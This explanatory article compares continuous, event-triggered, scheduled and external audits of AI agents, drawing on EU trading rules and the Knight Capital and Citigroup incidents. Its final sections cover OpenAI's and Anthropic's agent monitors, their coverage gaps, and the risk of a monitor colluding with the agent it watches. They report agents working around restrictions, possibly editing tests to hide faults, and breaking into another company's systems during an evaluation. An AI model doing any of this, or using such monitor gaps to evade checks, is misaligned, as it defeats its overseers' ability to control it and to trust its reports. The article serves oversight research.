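# Four ways to audit AI agents: continuous self-audit, event-triggered alerts, scheduled review and external inspection

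## The four types of audit and how to compare them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or making payments. An audit uses evidence to check whether a system or organisation followed a stated rule. An organisation that runs agents can audit them continuously, when an alarm goes off, on fixed dates, or when an outsider asks to inspect them. These approaches differ in price, speed and what they miss, and many organisations and regulators combine them.

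### Why agents are harder to audit than older models

Most current agents are language models connected to tools, such as a database, a web browser or an email account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with the language model determining which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running. A customer-service agent might retrieve a support ticket, look up the account, draft a reply, check the draft against a policy and send it. Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent can take different steps to do the same task on different days. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products.

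Banks have long audited models, but those models did much less than agents do. A credit scorecard takes fixed inputs and returns a number, so the bank can test it and rely on the result until someone at the bank changes the scorecard. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes what stops working when an agent replaces the scorecard. An agent writes to databases, executes trades and sends messages to customers, so it can do damage before anyone has looked at its output. Its behaviour also varies from run to run, so a test certifies only the behaviour that occurred during the test. Finally, an outside company usually supplies the underlying model and can change it when it chooses, so an agent that passed yesterday may be running on a different model today without the bank having changed anything.

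*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers regularly retrain AI services after launch, so audits have to continue during operation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that one-time certification is insufficient for agents.

The amount of agent activity also limits human review. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports remarks by Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. He said that a person reads each of a chatbot's answers, whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. Agents that trade in financial markets operate continuously, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) assumes that human reviewers cannot read every decision.

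Even a reviewer who reads every action could miss a breach by judging each one separately. Suppose an agent reads a customer database and later emails someone outside the company. Each step may be within its permissions, but together they may amount to a data leak. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about take this form. The auditor therefore needs the run record, which is the stored account of what the agent saw and did during a task and, where available, its reasoning.

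*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that blocking bad actions before they happen matters a great deal but doesn't replace auditing, because somebody still has to be able to answer for what the agent did. Blocking and auditing also share machinery. In the paper's feasibility tests, a check before each action added less than ten milliseconds and produced tamper-evident records as a by-product.

### The four types

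Continuous self-audit is automated checking of all or nearly all of an agent's activity, by the agent itself or by the organisation that runs it. For example, a shop whose agent handles refunds could check every refund against its refund policy using a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that reads run records and flags suspected breaches.

An event-triggered alert is a notice or review set off by a defined event, such as a breached limit, an incident or a model change. The shop might set its system to message the finance manager whenever refunds pass $5,000 in an hour.

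In a scheduled review, insiders or hired outsiders audit the agent at fixed intervals. Every January, for example, an accounting firm might sample the previous year's refunds and trace each one to a receipt. In an external inspection, a regulator or independent investigator obtains access to records, systems or staff. After a run of complaints, for instance, a consumer-protection agency might demand the shop's refund records and interview the people who set up the agent.

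### Where continuous auditing came from

Continuous auditing is older than language models and comes from accounting. In the late 1980s, AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS) for internal auditors dealing with large paperless computer systems. Bell Labs' record of a paper on it, *Continuous Process Audit System*, is dated October 1989. Vasarhelyi and Halper then set out the method and contrasted it with traditional auditing in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted in 2018).

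*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes CPAS, software that copied reports the audited system already produced, loaded the figures into a database on a separate workstation, and tested them against relationships that auditors had written down. In a billing system, for example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed error checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back. A deviation beyond a set threshold raised an alarm. The software could run every day the tests that auditors would normally run once a year, and the auditors needed to step in only for the exceptions.

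This cost more to start than a traditional audit, because somebody first had to describe the whole system to the audit software. Vasarhelyi also suspected that most organisations lacked the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. AI auditing has been slow to follow the accountants. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) found that AI audits were still manual, laborious and mostly one-off.

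### When the check happens and who does it

CPAS already combined two of these types, using continuous checks to trigger event-based reviews. Low-level alarms went to operating managers, more serious ones called in the auditor and triggered what Vasarhelyi calls "exception audits", and the most serious warned top management.

Mixtures like this are possible because the four labels describe two separate things, when the check happens and who does it. A check can happen continuously, after an event, on a set date or on demand, and it can be done by the agent, its operator, a hired auditor or a regulator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify timing and auditor separately. They divide audits of past behaviour into ad hoc, continuous and periodic ones. They divide auditors into insiders, outsiders whom the audited organisation hires, and third parties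 whom it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

The term "continuous self-audit" specifies both when the audit happens and who does it. "Scheduled review" specifies only the timing, and "external inspection" mainly specifies the auditor. An external inspector can also be present continuously, and in some industries the law requires it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

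Malta built most of the combinations into a single certification scheme for AI systems. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme from the regulator's side. Certification is voluntary unless another authority requires it for its sector. A certified system normally runs inside a "harness", software that monitors inputs and outputs and handles anything outside the declared limits. A separate store records the system's behaviour in real time. An independent auditor, appointed by the applicant and approved by the authority, examines the system before certification, after every material change, and at renewal every two years. The operator must also have a technical administrator who can intervene when the authority demands it, for example by halting the system or restoring an earlier model. Malta's scheme is a layered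 regime, meaning a set of rules or practices that uses several types of audit together.

| When the check happens | By the organisation itself | By an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the time | CPAS testing a financial system's figures every day | A federal inspector in a US meat plant |
| On an event | An exception audit after a CPAS alarm | A new audit after a material change to a system certified in Malta |
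| On a date | A yearly internal audit of a high-risk area | Malta's renewal audit every two years |
| On demand | A review that the board orders from its own auditors | An unannounced visit to a food or drug factory |

### Five measures

**Cost** includes the auditors, their software and the working time of the people who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that a formal internal audit often takes several weeks and that repeating it quarterly pulls engineers and safety staff away from their work. Continuous auditing avoids these interruptions because automated systems supply the evidence, but the organisation has to pay for those systems up front and then maintain them.

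**Detection delay** is the time from the start of a fault to its discovery by someone able to act on it. For reviews at regular intervals there is a simple formula. Let T be the time between reviews and d the probability that any one review catches the fault. Assume that the fault starts at a random moment and lasts until someone finds it. The next review is then T/2 away on average. Catching the fault takes 1/d reviews on average, which adds 1/d − 1 further waits of length T. The total comes to

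mean delay = T(1/d − 1/2).

With yearly reviews (T = 12 months) that each have an even chance of catching the fault (d = 0.5), the mean delay is 18 months. Reviewing every six months cuts it to 9 months. Yearly reviews that are certain to catch the fault cut it to 6 months, so in this example improving each review helps more than holding reviews twice as often.

The formula overstates how well real reviews work in two ways. It assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding a fault, but an auditor who runs the same test every year may miss the same fault every year. It also assumes that reviews are instantaneous, but even the "rapid" reviews that Gomez and colleagues discuss take six to eight weeks. A single audit is worse still, because it cannfind a fault that starts after it. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes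 one as a baseline, placed about halfway through twelve rounds of reporting.

**Coverage** is the share of actions, systems and kinds of fault that an audit can detect. Even continuous audits rarely have full coverage. Waltersdorfer and colleagues say that tracking everything is seldom feasible, partly for reasons of privacy and data management. Audits can also miss entire agents, because staff may start them without registering them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a control system limited to registered agents covers only those whose owners follow the rules, and those agents are not the main worry.

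When an auditor reads a random sample instead of everything, the chance of drawing at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

where n is the number of actions in the sample and p is the breach rate, the share of all actions that break the rule. If one action in a hundred is a breach (p = 0.01), a sample of 100 actions contains at least one with probability 63%. That sounds respectable, but rare breaches are another matter. Take an agent that performs a million actions a month, of which one in ten thousand is a breach. It commits 100 breaches a month, and a sample of 100 actions has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. To reach 95% the auditor would have to read roughly 30,000 actions. Drawing a breach is also not the same as recognising it. For breaches that show only in a sequence, like the database read followed by the email, the auditor has to sample whole runs, with n and p counting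 runs instead of actions.

**Alert precision** is the share of alerts that point to a real fault. It depends on the breach rate b, the detection rate s (the share of breaches that raise an alert) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of innocent actions that raise one):

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, and the agent breaks the rule once in a thousand actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are breaches, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 999 innocent actions. Only about 8% of its alerts are real. Catching every breach would raise that share only to 9%, while cutting false alarms to one in a thousand innocent actions would raise it to 47%. But a stricter threshold for flagging actions, which reduces false alarms, usually misses more breaches. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which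 the auditor's choice of threshold sets the rate of one kind of error or the other.

**Independence** is how free the auditor is from the audited party's money, software and control over the evidence. It is a matter of degree, and there is no formula for it. In-house auditors know the systems well, but outsiders may see their work as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. Hired firms look more independent, but less so if they also sell consulting to the same client.

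*AI Agent Observability in Finance* warns that when one AI model checks another, the result is just one more statement by management unless each finding rests on records produced by ordinary, predictable software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* leaves open whether humans, simpler AI or other certified agents should do the auditing.

Independence can also cause delays. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recommends external audits to counter developers' subjectivity when they audit their own systems, but cautions that an outside audit after a product's release can delay repairs while the harm spreads.

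## Automated trading in the EU and the Knight Capital loss

Trading software caused costly accidents long before AI agents existed. It places orders faster than a person could approve them, and a small coding mistake can cause large losses. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading. The EU's detailed rules for trading algorithms, which have applied since January 2018, use all four types of audit.

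### What the EU rules require

The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, or MiFID II, covers trading in which a computer decides some part of an order, such as its price or size, with little or no human involvement. Article 17 requires firms to test and monitor these systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties. A version of it remains part of UK law.

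| Duty | Who performs it | How fast | On what evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time monitoring (RTS 6, Article 16) | The trader in charge of the algorithm, and risk staff who do not report to that trader | Alerts within five seconds of the event | Live trading activity |
| Kill function (Article 12) | The firm | Immediately | Data linking each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client |
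| Review before a material change (Article 11) | A person whom senior management designates | Before the change goes live | The proposed change |
| Surveillance for market manipulation (Article 13) | An automated system, with staff who report to the compliance department | By the start of the next trading day, or its end where people do part of the work | Order and transaction data that the firm can replay |
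| Self-assessment and validation report (Article 9) | Risk staff write it, internal auditors audit it, senior managers approve it | Every year | The firm's algorithms, approval procedures, emergency plans and stress tests |
| Order records (Article 28) | Firms that trade at high frequency | Immediately after each order, with storage for five years | Details of every order, including the person or algorithm behind the decision |
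| Answers to the regulator (MiFID II, Article 17) | The firm, when its home regulator asks | On a regular or ad hoc basis | Descriptions of strategies, limits and controls |

Real-time monitoring combines a continuous self-audit with event-triggered alerts. Requiring a second watcher adds a modest degree of independence. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the head of a trading desk does not qualify as the second watcher, because that person is not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the power to challenge the traders.

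The five-second limit applies only to the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible, but the rules set no specific time limit for either.

RTS 6 also requires firms to automatically block orders whose price, value or size falls outside set limits, and to cap the number of messages an algorithm can send. Firms must also use an execution throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has run. When the count reaches a preset number, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on.

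The kill function lets the firm cancel some or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange at once. It can't reverse trades that have already happened. To cancel only the faulty orders, the firm needs good records of which algorithm sent each one.

The annual self-assessment is a scheduled review by insiders. As part of it, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also fix any deficiencies the report identifies.

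Most of the evidence comes from the firm itself, which is a weakness, but exchanges, brokers and clearing houses partly offset it by keeping their own records of the same trades. RTS 6 requires firms to compare their logs with those records, in real time where the other party supplies the data in real time. If a firm lost or altered part of its log, the comparison would probably show a mismatch.

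External inspection starts when a firm notifies its home regulator, and the regulator of each exchange it uses, that it trades by algorithm, as it must. The home regulator can then demand the descriptions listed in the table. Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

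Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if an order had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

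In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's old activation setting. Knight began installing the code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

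The first signs of trouble appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router processed some orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff, but nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

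Knight had no procedure for an emergency like this, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because the old Power Peg code on those servers then began processing orders too.

When the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC fined Knight $12 million, censured it and made it pay for an independent consultant, who would review its software development and risk controls and report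 to both the firm and the SEC.

### Why the warnings and reviews failed

Detection delay is the time until a system produces a warning plus the time until someone able to act reads and understands it. At Knight the warnings came 89 minutes before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read such messages. If nobody read them, the second part of the delay could last indefinitely, and a faster or more accurate warning would not have helped. All 97 emails resulted from a real fault, so their alert precision was perfect, but Knight's staff did not use them to diagnose the problem even after the losses began.

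As soon as the market opened, some senior employees noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. That account had a limit of $2 million, but breaching it didn't stop any orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

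Knight also had scheduled reviews. A US rule that took effect in July 2011 required brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain risk controls, review them at least once a year and have the chief executive certify them. Knight's first assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed. Neither the first assessment nor the later reviews considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In the delay formula for regular reviews, the detection probability for this fault was therefore zero, so holding the same reviews every month would not have found it.

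Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Which EU duties would have helped

The execution throttle is the later EU rule that most closely matches Knight's accident. It limits repeated executions, so it could have shut the strategy down early without anyone having to understand the fault. The cap on messages would have worked similarly. Both act on the orders themselves, so they would have worked even if nobody read the emails.

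The rule on reviewing changes fits Knight's case less closely. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review a material change before it goes live, and the firm must record who made the change and who approved it. But Knight's mistake came during installation, so a reviewer could have approved good code without learning that one server lacked it. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the error, but RTS 6 does not explicitly require one. Its requirement to retest after substantial changes might have exposed the missing counter in 2005, if Knight had considered moving the counter a substantial change.

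The five-second alert probably would not have directly prompted Knight's staff to act on the 97 emails. The rule concerns signs of disorderly or unexpected trading, and an EU firm could still treat an obscure internal error message as routine. The rule would have been far more useful after 9:30, when the growing position would have set off an alert to a trader and to separate risk staff, both with a legal duty to respond.

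A kill function alone would not have been enough either, because it cancels only outstanding orders. Power Peg's orders were trading almost as fast as the router could send them, and the router could have kept sending more. Knight needed to disconnect the router. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and a policy on when to use the kill function.

The annual self-assessment would have added the least, because Knight already held annual reviews. The EU version has a wider scope and adds an internal audit of the finished report, but it still relies on somebody thinking to ask about the router.

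### How firms have done under the rules

These duties can fail in a firm that is subject to them, as they did at Citigroup's London trading arm. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the timeline. At 8:56 a pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Automatic blocks stopped more than half of the order and further controls suspended much of the rest, but $1.4 billion of shares had been sold by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

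The monitoring staff contributed nothing to that discovery. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk did not act on 284 real-time alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, adds that a separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31 but received no reply. Unlike Knight, Citigroup had assigned people to read its alerts, but that arrangement failed on the day of the error.

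An earlier incident at Citigroup looked more like Knight's. In May 2021 one of its systems began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. Four months earlier, technicians had switched off a redundant check, and because of a software bug this also disabled the control against duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitors relied on that control for their alerts, so they saw nothing, and the exchange noticed the problem instead. Two layers of audit that depend on the same software can fail together. In this case only the exchange, an outsider with its own view of the orders, was unaffected.

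Scheduled reviews at Citigroup did find the weaknesses. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode warnings, including in the order system involved in 2022. They cautioned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. The PRA also criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Citigroup fixed many of the problems during this period, but the accident still happened 21 months after the auditors' report. Detection delay does not include the time a firm takes to fix the problems its auditors find. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

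More recent reviews are more favourable to the industry. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, using their latest self-assessments, a data request and meetings. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. The weaknesses were mostly in work done by people. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts. The regulator required two of the ten firms to formally attest to their progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

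ESMA drew on a joint review that national regulators carried out in 2024, after a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had built the required controls into their trading, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In non-binding guidance, ESMA now asks firms to prevent loops by checking that the child orders together don't exceed the parent order. In 2013, the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check of this kind on its router.

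ESMA makes recommendations on AI but gives no figures on how many firms follow them. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, so ESMA applies the existing duties to it. It says firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It considers it good practice for firms to think about retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some firms now use AI to generate trading signals that a conventional algorithm carries out, often with no human in between, and ESMA wants them to account for this when setting their limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

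### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Trading algorithms and AI agents can both do a lot of damage before a person understands what is happening, so a limit that stops the system automatically is more useful than a warning. A company that runs agents could have the same failures as Knight, such as an update that reaches only some machines or error messages that go to a shared inbox. Several of the EU duties can be applied to agents with little change, including assigning a named person to every alert, recording which agent took which action, and having a tested way to shut an agent down.

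The comparison is weaker for the rules themselves, because many rules for agents are harder to check than trading limits. An order's price, size and value and the firm's total exposure are all numbers, so software can compare them with a limit almost instantly and with no doubt about the result. Some rules for agents are like this, such as a cap on refunds or on spending per hour. Many others depend on context, such as whether an agent disclosed more about a customer than it needed to or went beyond what its user had asked for. To check these, a monitor has to interpret what happened, and it will sometimes miss violations and sometimes flag acceptable actions.

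Trading also has rules of this kind, and the European Commission gave firms much longer to check compliance with them. A burst of cancelled orders might be market manipulation or ordinary caution, and telling them apart can require looking at other trades and asking about the trader's purpose. RTS 6 therefore allows surveillance alerts for manipulation to arrive the next trading day, and requires firms to review each year how many alerts are false alarms and how many cases they miss. For much of what an agent's auditor does, these next-day alerts are a better model than the five-second alert. However, the FCA found staff struggling with the volume of surveillance alerts. Some of the better firms in its review investigated a random sample of closed alerts again, which gives an estimate of how often the first reviewer was wrong.

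Agents also lack some of the outside help that traders have. An exchange keeps its own copy of every order and may notice a fault before the firm does, as one did with Citigroup in 2021. When an agent edits files on its owner's servers, usually no outside party has a matching record. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by accident, though at a loss, but a company can't take back confidential data that its agent has emailed to a stranger.

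## OpenAI's continuous monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a second AI model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads the run records to check whether the agents followed rules that depend on context.

AI developers now use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the companies' worry that a misaligned model could exploit its access to this work, for example by sabotaging research into AI risks. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers and users don't want. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about monitoring their internal agents.

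### How the monitor works

OpenAI described its system in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. When an agent finishes a run, the system sends the full record to a monitor, which at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. The record includes every tool call the agent made (such as a command to run a program) and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitor checks the record for signs of misalignment and gives each suspicious run a category and a severity. People review the serious cases, judge whether the behaviour is a real concern and decide how to respond.

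The reasoning matters because an agent's actions can be ambiguous. An agent that edits a failing test may be correcting a mistake in the test or hiding a fault in its own code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The monitor therefore depends on agents continuing to reason in a form it can read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra, argues that some of this visibility has already been lost and that OpenAI understates the loss.

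### The published figures

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the monitor reviewed each run within 30 minutes of completion. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups. Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top severity. The typical problem was an agent too eager to work around a restriction to finish its user's task. OpenAI had seen no evidence of agents pursuing aims of their own, such as self-preservation.

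"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so at most one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. Moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, which a small team could read. The absence of top-severity alerts is harder to interpret, because the monitor could have missed a very serious breach or rated it too low.

The 30 minutes also start at the end of the run, whereas detection delay starts with the fault. If an agent breaks a rule ten minutes into a six-hour run, more than six hours could pass before the monitor flags it, and a person still has to read the alert. This is much faster than a yearly review, but too slow to prevent the damage.

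Outsiders later checked the coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The two employees could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of the wider agent traffic they examined was eligible, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026).

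The 99.9% and 99.2% figures come from different months and may not measure quite the same thing, but the unmonitored share is eight times as large in the later estimate. If these shares applied evenly across 20 million runs, 160,000 runs would go unmonitored instead of 20,000. The wider range of agents matters more, since an agent doesn't have to be a coding agent to do harm. Coverage also depends on where a company leaves its safeguards on. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, certain safeguards were disabled in the evaluation in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

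In August 2026 Anthropic reported lower coverage than OpenAI. One of its main monitors covered roughly half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) its agents processed. A further automated stage removed likely false alarms and left about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. That is also about seven a day, although the two companies' alerts may not be comparable.

### Why matching employees' reports can't give the miss rate

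OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with the cases that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with others that nobody had reported. Catching the reported cases is a basic test, since employees had noticed them in passing.

But outsiders learn little from the comparison if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, as GovAI points out. Suppose agents commit 100 blatant breaches and 100 subtle ones. Employees report ten of the blatant ones, and the monitor flags all of the blatant ones but none of the subtle ones. The monitor has then caught every breach that employees reported and 90 more, but missed half of the total.

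Ecologists have a standard way to estimate a whole population from two incomplete counts, and it shows which assumption fails here. If employees find E breaches, the monitor finds M, and B appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = E × M / B.

In the example, this gives 10 × 100 / 10 = 100, although the true number is 200. The formula works only if the monitor is no more likely to catch a breach that employees notice than any other breach. In practice, blatant breaches are easier for both to spot. Whenever the monitor flags every breach that employees report, B equals E and the formula returns M, so the estimate always implies that the monitor found everything.

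A better test is to plant synthetic attacks, which are run records written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitor flags. Both companies do this. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing this number but not how many of the flagged records survive the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them, the whole system catches only about 65%. GovAI wants companies to publish the result of each stage and the time from attack to detection. It adds that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

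OpenAI has since extended both the monitor and its tests. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists several automated layers before the human response. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. A model then reviews runs, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitoring. The traffic audits could come closest to measuring the monitor's real miss rate, provided they include runs it passed as harmless.

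In September OpenAI also began publishing individual cases under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six. These show outsiders what kinds of fault occur, but they can't show how often because they are only a selection.

### Checking before, during or after an action

A monitor that reads runs after they finish can't stop any of the actions in them. The alternative is to check each action before it happens, most simply by asking the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

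Anthropic responded with auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each tool call before it runs for dangers such as mass file deletion or theft of sensitive data. Safe actions go ahead. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find another approach or ask the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

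In Anthropic's own tests on 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage of the check wrongly flagged 8.5%. Adding a second stage, which reconsiders what the first has flagged, cut this to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 harmless tool calls would have about one blocked by mistake. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The sample is small, but 17% is too many misses for anyone to rely on this check alone.

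Checking actions beforehand can also use much more computing than checking them afterward, depending on how much the checker reads. Suppose a run has 100 actions and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the finished record once reads 100,000 tokens. A checker that rereads the whole record before every action reads about 5 million, or 50 times as many. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier calculations or by showing the checker less, but a checker that sees only the latest action will miss breaches that show only across a sequence of actions. A one-second check before each of 1,000 actions also adds about 17 minutes to a run. The computing costs money too, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* mentions a charge for "classifier overhead" that the company planned to drop.

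OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. Some involved a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a run as it develops and can pause it. When it does, the user inspects the session and decides whether the agent may continue.

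To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way the second time, and OpenAI graded its own misses. OpenAI describes the first version of the system as deliberately conservative and has been adjusting it since to cut unnecessary interruptions.

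| | After the run | During the run | Before each action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on a harmful action | None, because it has already happened | Can stop the steps that follow | Can stop the action itself |
| Computing | One reading of the full record | Repeated checks as the record grows | A check for every tool call |
| Delay to the agent's work | None | A stop whenever the monitor pauses the run | A short wait at every tool call |
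| People's time | Staff read the flagged runs | The user inspects each paused session | The user steps in when the agent can't get past a block |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections, but they can be used together. A quick check can stop an obviously destructive command, and a slower, stronger model can read the whole run afterwards for anything the check missed.

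### Whether a model goes easy on its own kind

When OpenAI published its March figures, one reader objected that using the latest model to monitor itself defeats the purpose, since the company monitors its models because it doesn't fully trust them. If the model had aims of its own, the copy acting as monitor might not report the copy acting as agent.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. The researcher still favoured using mainly the strongest models as monitors for now, partly because the misbehaviour found so far came from an excessive focus on finishing the task. OpenAI also checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models help if they don't share the newer model's aims or blind spots. But they are usually less capable, so they may miss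 things that only the newest model would detect, and all of the monitors still come from OpenAI.

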